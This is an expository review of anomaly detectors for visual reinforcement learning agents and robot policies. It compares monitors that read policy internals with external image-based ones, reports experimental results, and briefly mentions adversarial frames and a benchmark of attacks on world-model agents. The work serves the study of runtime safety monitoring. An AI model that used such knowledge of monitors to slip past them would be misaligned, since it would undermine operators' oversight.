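# Detecting anomalous observations in visual reinforcement learning agents without access to policy internals

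## What the detector has to do

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot or a real vehicle. At every time step it receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward over a run. In visual reinforcement learning the observations are camera images.

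After training, engineers usually freeze the policy and deploy the agent, which eventually meets conditions that its training didn't cover. The network still turns any input into an action. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, describe this as silent failure, in which the agent keeps issuing commands with no sign that the input is abnormal. An anomaly detector is a separate program that runs alongside the agent and warns of abnormal inputs. Without access to the policy's internals, it has to work from the images and, often, the actions the agent carries out.

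Suppose a small drone has learned to land on a painted pad using one downward-facing camera. It trained in still air with a clean lens. On one later flight the lens fogs over, and on another a crosswind pushes the drone sideways. The policy keeps steering, and a good detector would raise an alarm on both flights.

### What one image leaves out

A single frame from the drone's camera shows where the pad is. It does not show how fast the drone is moving, or whether there is any wind. Researchers describe such a situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP): the world has a true state, the agent receives only a partial view of it, and the next state depends on the present state and action alone. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, write the process as four probability distributions. With s for the hidden state,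 x for the image, a for the action, r for the reward and t for the time step, they are:

- transition: sₜ ~ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- observation: xₜ ~ p(xₜ | sₜ)
- reward: rₜ ~ p(rₜ | sₜ)
- policy: aₜ ~ p(aₜ | x₁…xₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and the bar means "given". The policy depends on the whole history of images and actions because the history supplies some of the information that a single frame lacks. For instance, two consecutive frames reveal the drone's speed. In one of the paper's test tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, the cart can even roll out of view because the camera is fixed.

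### Normal means "like the record"

Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong on a landing, so detector designers start from nominal data, the record of normal operation, and treat any departure from it as an anomaly. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this using a context c, such as "still air, clean lens", that determines both how the environment changes and what the agent can observe. Every context is either normal or anomalous, and the ideal detector is a density p for which p(c) > p(c′) whenever c is normal and c′ is anomalous. In practice, the detector never receives c and has to infer it from what the agent encounters, and the nominal data cover only some of the normal contexts.

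A definition of this kind makes the detector's results depend on what its data happens to contain. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, point out that large collections of real driving data contain oddities that nobody has labelled. A model trained on this data learns to treat those oddities as normal and will not flag them later. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the drone always approached from the south during training, its first approach from the north counts as anomalous, even though the lens and air have not changed. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) calls this case state-based out-of-distribution execution and distinguishes it from the environment-based kind, in which the world responds differently to actions.

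### Fog and wind

The fogged lens causes a sensory anomaly because it changes the POMDP's observation function. The drone moves as before, but the same state produces a different image. The crosswind changes the transition function, so the same command from the same position leads somewhere else. This is a dynamics anomaly. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call dynamics anomalies "semantic anomalies".

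The distinction concerns the cause, which the images alone may not reveal. A detector that works from camera images can detect the wind only when the images show the pad sliding out of frame. Fog can make the policy steer badly, which takes the drone to positions it never visited in training. As an example of an event that is both, Nasvytis and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice obscures the camera's view and makes the road slippery. They argue that a good detector should catch either kind.

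Anomalies also differ in how long they last. A dropped frame or a single gust is over in a moment, but a smudge on the lens stays. Nasvytis and colleagues note that a smudge produces a series of readings with the same systematic error, unlike the independent random noise that earlier test suites injected. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use "novelty" only for permanent changes in the observations or the dynamics, not for one-off errors. They add that the agent may not encounter a permanent change straight away; a bent landing leg, for example, has no effect until touchdown.

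### Words that shift between papers

Papers use terms such as "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" differently, which affects which results a reader can compare. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), a survey from general machine learning, defines them using horses as the normal case. A zebra is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. An outlier is an improbable horse. A novelty is a new breed of horse, a new region of a normal range that changes over time. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for samples that belong to none of the classes in the training set.

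Reinforcement learning has no such classes, and authors have adapted the terms differently. The survey's example of a novelty is still a horse, whereas Zollicoffer and colleagues treat novelty as a reason to halt the agent or retrain it. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, coined "out-of-distribution dynamics" for a change in the dynamics of a process relative to training, but they also include corrupted sensor readings. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, object to that usage and reserve "OOD" for severe changes to the decision process itself, which excludes sensor noise. A year later, in *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues use "novel", "unknown" and "OOD" interchangeably. Nasvytis and colleagues propose "generalized OOD detection" to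 cover both sensory and dynamics anomalies.

The word "anomaly" can cover less than it suggests. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, monitor a robotic crane with external cameras. Human operators drive the crane, so there is no learned policy to read, and the detector works on joint positions and operator commands that other software estimates from the images. The team wanted to measure the detection of faults in the crane, so it excluded every episode with a blocked sensor or a payload out of view. Its results are therefore relevant to the drone in the wind but not to the drone in the fog.

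### The task, stated formally

The work has two stages. Before deployment, the designers collect nominal trajectories, sequences of the form x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, usually by running the finished policy in its training environment. From these they fit a scoring function g and choose a threshold τ. During deployment the detector computes one anomaly score at each time step,

Aₜ = g(x₁…xₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁),

and in the simplest version it raises an alarm whenever Aₜ exceeds τ. The 2023 paper by Haider and colleagues follows this plan closely. They run the policy, split the recorded transitions into two parts, fit a model of the dynamics on one part and set τ on the other. Each new transition then counts as anomalous if the error of the model's prediction is too large. Their observations are low-dimensional state vectors instead of images, and their detector uses the executed action but nothing from inside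 the policy.

Müller and colleagues list conditions that make the task realistic. Nominal data are plentiful, but nobody can collect a representative set of anomalies, which rules out ordinary supervised learning. Rewards are usually unavailable after deployment, because someone or something would have to grade every action as it happens. The detector should raise few false alarms, because operators stop heeding a system that raises many, and it should respond within a few time steps. Using only data from nominal flights, the drone's designers can choose τ so that, say, one normal landing in a hundred sets off an alarm, but they cannot know what share of fogged or windblown landings the same τ will catch.

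### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The drone may land well even if fresh snow around the pad gives it a view unlike anything in its training. Doubling the battery's weight, however, doesn't change the camera's view until the motors respond. Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues also argue against this idea and support their argument with an experiment.

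They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. Each observation was a state vector of 25 numbers describing the positions and movements of the gripper and box and the target's location, with no images. Then they changed the box without retraining the arm, ran 100 episodes for each change, and counted an episode as critical if the box fell from more than 10 centimetres. These counts describe the arm's performance without a detector.

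| Condition | Successful episodes | Critical episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99 | 0 |
| Box placed near the table's edge | 89 | 12 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 |

A box near the edge is visible in the first observation, but the heavy box can be detected only once the arm is holding it. The heavy box also led to more than twice as many dangerous drops. The last row adds up to more than 100, so in at least 12 episodes the arm dropped the heavy box dangerously and still delivered it, which a supervisor watching only the success rate would have missed.

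Haider and colleagues (2023) argue that a detector should not raise an alarm about minor changes if the policy performs as before. Müller and colleagues are warier of ignoring whatever the task does not need. They give the example of a car whose only goal is to travel along a highway, which may drive past signs of a forest fire that a detector could have reported to the operator. A detector without access to the policy cannot look up which changes the policy tolerates, so it is poorly placed to decide case by case which ones to ignore. Its score measures how unfamiliar an observation is, and someone else has to judge whether it is dangerous.

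### A model that predicts the next image

To detect the wind, a detector needs an estimate of where the drone should have been. A world model, which learns to predict what comes next from the history and the action taken, can provide one. The best-known design is the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced for planning from images. DreamerV3 uses a later version of it, and Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested that agent on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). More recently, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) builds a robot-learning system with out-of-distribution detection on DreamerV3. Four parts of the recurrent state-space model matter for detection.

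- **Recurrent state**, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁): a running summary of everything up to the last action, before the current image arrives.
- **Prior**, p(zₜ | hₜ): a prediction, from that summary alone, of the latent zₜ, a compact code for the present moment.
- **Posterior**, p(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ): the estimate of the same latent once the model has also processed the current image.
- **Image decoder**, p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ): a network that turns the summary and the latent back into a picture.

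The summary h is deterministic and the latent z is random because, according to the 2018 paper, a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, while a purely random one has trouble carrying information across many steps. Training rewards good reconstructions and pulls the prior and the posterior towards each other, so the two come to agree closely on nominal flights. On the windy flight, after a command to descend, the prior still describes a pad in the centre of the frame, but the posterior describes one near the edge. A detector can use the gap between them as one signal.

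The model can also run without new images, by feeding samples from the prior back into f. In one demonstration, DreamerV3's model took five frames from a maze and the full list of actions and predicted the next 45 frames. Dreamer's policy takes h and z as input, so this world model is part of the agent. A detector without access to the agent's internals can train its own world model from recorded images and actions.

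Two obstacles remain. The first is the size of the images. Even a small colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, against 25 for the robot arm, and shadows or grass can change thousands of them without affecting the landing. The second is that time steps depend on one another. Zollicoffer and colleagues warn against methods that treat each observation as an independent draw, because they lose the context. For example, the drone's camera should show the pad filling the whole frame at touchdown, but the same picture two seconds into the descent means something has gone badly wrong.

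## What a detector may read from the agent

An operator who built the drone's software can inspect all of it, while one who bought the drone may have only the camera feed. Published detectors cover four levels of access.

| Access | What the detector reads | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Hidden activations, action probabilities or value estimates | How the network spreads its probability over the possible commands |
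| Agent's world model | The latent states and predictions that the agent itself uses | The gap between the agent's own prior and posterior |
| Observations and executed actions | Images, and the commands sent to the motors | Where the pad moved after the command to descend |
| Observations only | Images | Where the pad moved |

Only detectors in the last two rows are agent-agnostic. An executed action counts as outside information because anyone can record it on its way to the motors. Planned actions are harder to classify. Many recent robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, carry out the first few and then plan again. The remaining actions never reach the motors, so a detector that uses them needs access to the policy's output.

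The second row is not agent-agnostic detection, although a detector can use a Dreamer agent's world model without opening the network that chooses actions. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), for example, uses the agent's world model. The policy acts on the same latent states, so one corrupted image can affect the action, the value estimate, the agent's memory and its imagined futures together, as *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such agents, points out. If the encoder gives a fogged pad the latent state of a clear one, the drone steers by the wrong state and the detector has nothing to flag. Retraining the agent also changes the latent states the detector depends on.

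### Uncertainty in the policy's outputs

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (*DEEDEE*, 2025) credit Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) with the first practical out-of-distribution detector for reinforcement learning. Sedlmeier's team used agents that estimate a value for each action, which is the total reward they expect to follow from it. The team gave the value network ten output heads and, in some versions, trained them on different random samples of the agent's experience. The heads tend to agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones, so the team used the variance of the ten estimates as the anomaly score.

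The tests used a small grid map and a lunar lander described by a state vector, with no camera images. The best F1 scores were 0.958 on the grid and 0.903 on the lander. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and its maximum is 1. When the team instead estimated uncertainty by dropout, running one network repeatedly with random units switched off, the best scores were 0.738 and 0.484. The performance of this type of detector is therefore limited by the quality of its uncertainty estimate.

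Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, moved to images, using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. The frames are 64 by 64 pixels in colour. The score is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities,

H(π(s)) = −Σ π(aᵢ | s) log π(aᵢ | s),

which is low when the policy strongly favours one action and high when it favours none. Training should lower the entropy on familiar frames and leave it higher elsewhere. Each policy trained on four levels, and frames from newly generated levels counted as anomalous. Of 40 training runs, 8 produced a policy that reached the maximum score. For comparison, the team fitted three detectors that used only the images: an autoencoder, which compresses each image and scores the error in rebuilding it, and two methods that learn to separate real data from artificial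 outliers.

| Detector | What it reads | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the fully trained policy | Policy | 0.63 |
| Entropy of the policy after one update | Barely trained policy | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder | Images | 0.65 |
| SO-GAAL (artificial outliers) | Images | 0.69 |
| MO-GAAL (artificial outliers) | Images | 0.65 |

The trained policy, the one an engineer would deploy, gave the worst detector in the table, and its AUROC varied between runs from 0.52 to 0.76. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the network first learns general visual features and later narrows them to those that earn reward. A policy that had learned to play unfamiliar levels well would also have low entropy there, and its low entropy would be justified.

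### Distances between hidden activations

A detector can also read the layer just before the action probabilities. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained on images from six Atari games. They grouped the layer's activations by the action the agent chose and fitted a Gaussian with a separate mean and covariance to each group. A new frame's score was its distance to the nearest group, adjusted for the spread of the data (the Mahalanobis distance). A robust variant estimated each Gaussian from the most tightly clustered part of the data.

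Half the test frames were anomalous, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The basic version was good at detecting adversarial frames, which contain small pixel changes that the researchers computed from the policy's weights to push it towards its least likely action. Accuracy on the larger changes was above 91% in all six games. But when frames from Asterix appeared in Breakout, accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 90.6% for the robust variant. The basic version probably did better on adversarial frames because they have to alter these activations to work, whereas a frame from another game need not alter them in any particular way. The researchers set the alarm threshold with a statistical formula, so some of the failures may be due to the threshold and not the distance.

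*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) applies the same idea to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies that follow written instructions and learn mainly from human demonstrations. It reads an internal state from just before the policy produces its final action. This state combines the camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own position. The robot's actions are continuous and have no classes, so a single Gaussian describes all the nominal data. The paper measures how well the distance separates failed runs from successful ones, which is a different task from detecting anomalies.

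The AUROC was 0.922 on 600 simulated runs with everyday objects and 0.912 on 240 runs of a real robot arm. Results varied more in a further test on four groups of simulated tasks. On tasks not used to fit the detector, the AUROC was 0.965 for the object tasks but only 0.581 for a group that tests spatial relations. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the distance may miss failures that occur close to the demonstrated states. The detector was still useful at the edge of the real arm's workspace, where the policy triggered the robot's protective stop in all 20 trials without it but in only 4 with it, because the detector halted the other 16 first.

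On the same spatial task group, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 for every monitor it tried. These monitors learned from both failed and successful runs, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a policy's activations can contain signs of failure that are missed by measuring distance from nominal data.

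### Checking whether the policy's plans agree

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024 that needs no access to the policy's weights or activations. It relies on the overlap between successive action chunks. Suppose a policy plans eight steps, carries out four and then plans eight more. The last four steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one, and a policy that is working properly should produce similar actions for them.

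Comparing one plan from each moment isn't enough, because a policy may choose at random between two good routes around an obstacle. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans each time and computes a statistical distance between the batches over the steps they share. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set on successful runs. This amounts to estimating the policy's action probabilities by sampling, which a recording of executed actions would not allow, so Sentinel belongs in the policy row of the first table.

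In a simulated box-closing task, the consistency check caught 99% of failures and passed 94% of successes. It caught only 44% of failures in tests dominated by cases where the robot confidently does the wrong thing. To catch these failures, Sentinel adds a second monitor that does not read the policy, a vision-language model that watches video of the robot and judges whether the task is progressing. Together, the two monitors caught 93% of failures.

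### The mentor experiment

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested the same detector with and without access to the agent's internals. The team trained the agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Whenever the anomaly score crossed a threshold, a second agent, trained on the test levels, chose the action for that step. An ideal detector would have triggered this help as soon as a misplaced coin appeared. The team ran each method on 1,000 random seeds and compared how often the agent got the coin when it received help equally often.

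The detector was Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map normal inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores new inputs by their distance from the sphere's centre. It worked clearly better on activations from the policy's penultimate layer than on raw frames. Raw frames barely improved on simple measures of the policy's action uncertainty, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. A detector without access to the policy's internals does seem to be at a disadvantage here, since it has to learn for itself what to look for in thousands of pixels.

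Other results from the experiment complicate that reading. Deep SVDD on the activations worked about as well as asking for help at random, and its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. The team then trained two help-seeking policies directly on the test levels to see how well a policy could use each input. The policy that saw raw frames asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw the activations asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations do not represent the coin. During training, the agent only had to run right. The raw frames did contain the evidence, but Deep SVDD failed to find it.

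### The case for staying outside

The simplest argument for detecting anomalies without policy internals is that many policies are closed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ActProbe* that nobody outside the developer can read the hidden states of a closed-source model. *RoboMonitor* (2026), from Siemens, uses only camera images and the task instruction, so it can monitor either a learned policy or a conventional task controller. An image-only detector can be more or less accurate than one that reads hidden states, depending on the policy. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared an image-only failure detector with SAFE, which reads a policy's hidden states. On one policy, balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures caught and successes passed, was 0.744 for the image-only detector and 0.687 for SAFE's better version. On another, it was 0.838 for the image-only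 detector and 0.869 for the same version of SAFE. Both detectors learned from labelled failures, which a detector fitted to nominal data doesn't have.

A second argument against reading the policy's activations is that their meaning can change when the weights are updated. Zhang and colleagues had to keep re-estimating their Gaussians when they used the method during training. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps learning after deployment, but the policy it reads is frozen, and someone has to label every run as a success or failure. An outside detector can keep working after an update, but only if the agent behaves much as it did before.

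The evidence is mixed on whether detectors can be reused across agents. In their survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write that monitors of policy internals need refitting for each policy, while external ones apply across policies. Huang and colleagues report that their detector, which reads the policy's emitted actions and no images, transfers to new policies without retraining. They also tested transfer to new tasks. For OpenVLA, a policy that outputs one action at a time, the detector needs only the size of each action, its change from the last, the elapsed time and a task description. Using the first quarter of each run, it had an AUROC of 0.763 on familiar tasks and 0.738 on new ones, while SAFE's fell from 0.809 to 0.679. Huang and colleagues attribute SAFE's drop to hidden features that mix the look of a scene with the policy's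 behaviour. But the score for the distance in *SentryVLA* dropped only from 0.982 to 0.965 on new object tasks, so the problem may lie partly in training a classifier on labelled failures.

The last argument is that an outside monitor need not share the policy's errors. The missing coin example and a comparison by Agia on the box-closing task both support this. Agia scored each run by how far its observations lay from nominal ones, using either the policy's own encoder or one of two general-purpose image networks. Under familiar conditions, the policy's encoder caught 25% of failures and both image networks caught all of them, although there were few failures. Under changed conditions, all three flagged every run, including the successes, while Sentinel's consistency check, which uses the policy's outputs, passed 93% of the successes. The policy's outputs therefore showed whether it was succeeding,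 which none of the encoders did. Separate networks can also make the same errors if they learn from the same recordings.

### Whose behaviour counts as normal

A detector that never reads the policy network can still depend heavily on the policy's behaviour, because its nominal data come from running a policy. The detector in *DEEDEE* uses only observations, which are low-dimensional state vectors, but it learns from recordings of an agent following its trained policy. A new policy that descends faster than the recorded one can therefore set off alarms, like the drone's first approach from the north.

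Recording the executed actions helps because a model given the command can distinguish a fast descent from a downdraught, provided the record includes similar commands. Aljaafari and colleagues compared their observation-only detector with the 2023 dynamics model by Haider and colleagues, which reads states and actions. When a strong outside force acted on a simulated reaching arm, the dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.98 and the observation-only detector 0.65. In a simulated pushing task with the same type of disturbance, the dynamics model had 0.80 and the observation-only detector 0.84. The two methods differ in much more than their use of actions, and both learn only from states that the recording policy visited.

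## Representing images so that they can be compared

To determine whether a new frame is unusual, a detector must measure its distance from the frames in the nominal reference. The simplest method treats each image as a list of pixel values and computes the Euclidean distance between two lists (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). This works badly, so most detectors first convert each image into a shorter representation. Every conversion discards some information about the image, and the detector cannot flag a change that affects only the discarded information.

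### Raw pixels

A 64 by 64 colour image from a self-driving car contains 12,288 numbers, each from 0 to 255. In one such image, the car ahead covers 5 by 5 pixels, or 75 numbers across the three colour channels. A camera fault that erases this car from the image might change each of those 75 numbers by 100. In another frame, the car is still visible but the sun has come out, raising all 12,288 numbers by 10.

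| Change | Numbers affected | Change in each | Sum of squares | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car missing | 75 | 100 | 750,000 | 866 |
| Sun comes out | 12,288 | 10 | 1,228,800 | 1,109 |

By this measure, the sunshine is a bigger anomaly than the missing car. Any threshold low enough to detect the missing car also flags the sunshine, and a brightening of just 8 would be enough to exceed that threshold.

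Another problem is that distances between points become more similar, relative to their size, as the number of dimensions grows. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points whose coordinates follow a standard normal distribution. In 300 dimensions, most distances are around 25 and none is below 20. The typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the spread stays at about 1. In 12,288 dimensions, the typical distance would be about 157. The nearest stored point would then be barely closer than the rest, and a little noise could change which point is nearest.

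In real images, however, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so their values are not independent random numbers. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) notes that this concentration of distances does not destroy the signal in data with a lot of redundancy. The lighting example is therefore the more serious objection to pixel distances, and it would apply even if the detector always found the nearest image.

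A detector could instead estimate how common each image is, but this takes a lot of data. The covariance matrix of a Gaussian over 12,288 numbers has about 75.5 million distinct entries. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of this matrix, which, without extra assumptions, exists only if the record holds more than 12,288 images. A normalizing flow, a more flexible density model, is a network that learns to transform nominal data into a standard Gaussian, so that anomalies should land far from the centre. But *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) shows that in high dimensions nominal and anomalous data can land at almost the same distance from the centre if the transformed anomalies also spread evenly around it.

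### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder's anomaly score is usually the squared error ‖x − g(f(x))‖², where f compresses the image x into a short code and g rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained only on nominal images should rebuild them well and other images badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors, warns that a powerful autoencoder can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs well.

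Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies perfectly. If every nominal data point has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3), an autoencoder can store each point as a single number and rebuild it without error. It can also rebuild (1000, 1000) without error, although that point is far from all the training data. They prove that a linear autoencoder's code defines a flat surface through the data, and that every point on this surface has zero reconstruction error, however distant it is. Many non-linear networks can fail in the same way because they behave almost linearly beyond the edge of their training data.

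Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They deliberately searched the possible codes for an image that resembled none of these digits but had a low error. They found one with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether the problem appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. They advise users to run such a search before relying on an autoencoder.

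Reconstruction methods can fail on natural images even when no one has searched for images that defeat them. In *InFeR*'s (2025) tests on robot navigation images, these methods had trouble detecting blocked paths when the scene had few visual features, and one of them also raised false alarms about harmless fine detail. A blank wall is easier to reconstruct than a leafy hedge, regardless of which one is blocking the path.

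Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2-Dreamer* that training on pixel reconstruction mostly rewards accuracy in large areas such as the background, at the expense of small objects that matter to the task. If an autoencoder leaves a distant car out of its reconstructed images, its error falls when the car disappears from the input.

### Features from a pretrained network

A detector can also use a vision network already trained on a large, general collection of images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which depend more on shapes, textures and objects than on exact pixel values. DINO, a widely used training method, needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give similar outputs for both.

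Features are still high-dimensional, often containing hundreds or thousands of numbers, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that the distance to the nearest point converges with the typical distance in these spaces too. Their advantage is that a change in the scene can alter them more than a change in lighting does.

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, built a detector of this kind for robot arms. It reads only images from a camera on the robot's wrist and nothing from the policy. It works as follows:

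1. Run the finished policy under normal conditions and save the images.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained network on these images using DINO.
3. Store the features of every saved image as the nominal reference.
4. For each new frame, compute its features and find the Euclidean distance to the nearest stored neighbour.
5. Flag the frame if that distance exceeds a threshold τ.

In the first task, a robot arm reached for a door handle using a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The reference set contained 3,700 real frames, some from runs in which a person steered the arm. A neural network converted each frame into 2,048 numbers. The team fine-tuned this network because the original version detected anomalies less well.

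To choose τ, they labelled another 692 frames. About a fifth contained an anomaly, such as a hand in front of the camera, an object covering the handle or an arm that was off course. They tried each frame's distance as the threshold and kept 29.7, which gave the best F-score. This step uses known anomalies, which a designer may not have, but the team notes that nominal data alone would be enough to set a threshold.

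On 467 new frames, the detector caught 79 of the 96 anomalous ones (82.3% recall) and wrongly flagged 28 of the 371 normal ones. Its precision was 73.8%. It processes 15 frames a second, so it would raise about one false alarm per second of normal operation. Many of the false alarms came from frames blurred by the robot's own motion.

The detector was still useful when Santhanam and colleagues connected it to a recovery routine that pauses the arm, nudges it or starts again from a new position. In 20 trials with deliberate anomalies, the policy never succeeded alone but succeeded 75% of the time with detection and recovery. Most of the remaining failures were collisions with the handle that the detector missed. The team then tested Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, on putting an object in a bowl. Success under anomalies rose only from 48% to 60%, or three more trials out of 25.

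Pretrained features can also be combined with reconstruction error. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) trained an autoencoder to reconstruct DINOv2 features instead of pixels. They used the reconstruction error to steer a simulated robot's planner away from predicted states unlike the training data. This detector therefore uses the agent's own world model. The planner finished closer to its goal in all three tasks, and DINOv2 features worked better than features from ResNet, an older network. The experiments measured planning performance, not how many anomalies the detector would catch.

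### Tokenizers and random projections

A tokenizer is an autoencoder that compresses images for use by another model. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) build a world model on NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer. The compressed latents keep much of an image's visual detail, whether or not it matters to the task, because a decoder must be able to rebuild the image from them. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compared six encoders as foundations for robot world models. Cosmos and a similar autoencoder scored well on pixel-level measures, but encoders trained to capture the content of a scene generally did better on planning and robot control. A detector may still need the visual detail, since fog on a lens changes the image without changing what is in the scene. However, keeping that detail also leads to more false alarms,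 and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change of background colour could set off their detector.

Random projection takes the least compute of these conversions and needs no training. It multiplies the pixel list by a fixed matrix of random numbers, so each output is a random weighted sum of all the pixels. With enough outputs, distances between images stay roughly the same. The projection makes the data small enough for a covariance estimate but preserves the faults of pixel distances, so in the example above, the sunshine would probably still affect the distance more than the missing car.

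Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested anomaly detectors on a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They used a random projection to reduce four stacked frames, 1,600 binary pixels in total, to 128 numbers. With these numbers as input, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.797, an autoencoder 0.788 and a kernel density estimate 0.693. The anomalies were three kinds of corrupted observation and a stuck control, and the detectors used neither the policy nor an agent's world model. A random projection can evidently keep information useful for detecting anomalies in a simple game. The team tested no other image representation, so the experiment does not show how pretrained features would compare.

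### Latents trained for prediction

An encoder can also learn by predicting its own future outputs. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that turns each image into 192 numbers, then uses them and the action to predict the numbers for the next image. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, so training doesn't reward it for encoding flicker and clutter that it can't predict. In *Contrastive World Models* (2026), an agent trained without reconstruction matched or beat Dreamer on two control tasks with moving distractions in the background. The gain was clearest on a simulated running cheetah.

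*LeWorldModel* tested its model in three simulated environments by either moving an object instantly to a random place or changing its colour. The score was the world model's prediction error and used no policy internals. It rose significantly after the jump in all three environments, but the rise after the colour change was smaller and not significant. Greater sensitivity to movement than to colour suits a detector of dynamics anomalies but may be wrong for a detector of camera faults. Pictures decoded from the latents also showed that the latents had partly lost fine details such as the angle of a robot's gripper.

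The preference was less dependable in later tests. In *Two Actions from One State* (2026), the same model's error after a jump was 1.3 times its error after a colour change in one environment, but 2.5 and 1.9 times in two others. A model trained on pairs of futures branching from the same state had ratios of 7.5, 3.4 and 3.0. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that colour changes raised the error of three such models even though the simulated objects behaved exactly as before. Training for prediction therefore reduces the influence of appearance but does not remove it.

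### Ignoring the sun but not the car

Ideally, a representation would change when a car goes missing but not when the sunlight changes. Training can make features insensitive to certain kinds of change, but someone has to choose which. Morihira and colleagues warn that randomly shifting training images can discard small objects, and that varying their colours does harm when colour matters to the task. Santhanam and colleagues cropped, recoloured and blurred their images during fine-tuning. That should help with changes in lighting, but it also makes the network less sensitive to mild blur, which could be an early sign of a dirty lens. Even with this training, motion blur still caused false alarms.

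To test for lost detail, Morihira and colleagues shrank important objects in a set of simulated control tasks, in one case to a third of their usual size. Their world model trains its latent state to match the encoder's features and penalizes redundancy between parts of that state, without using reconstruction or altered images. Agents using this model scored substantially higher on the tasks with shrunken objects than agents using the alternatives. This suggests that the latent state kept more of the small detail, although the team did not measure anomaly detection.

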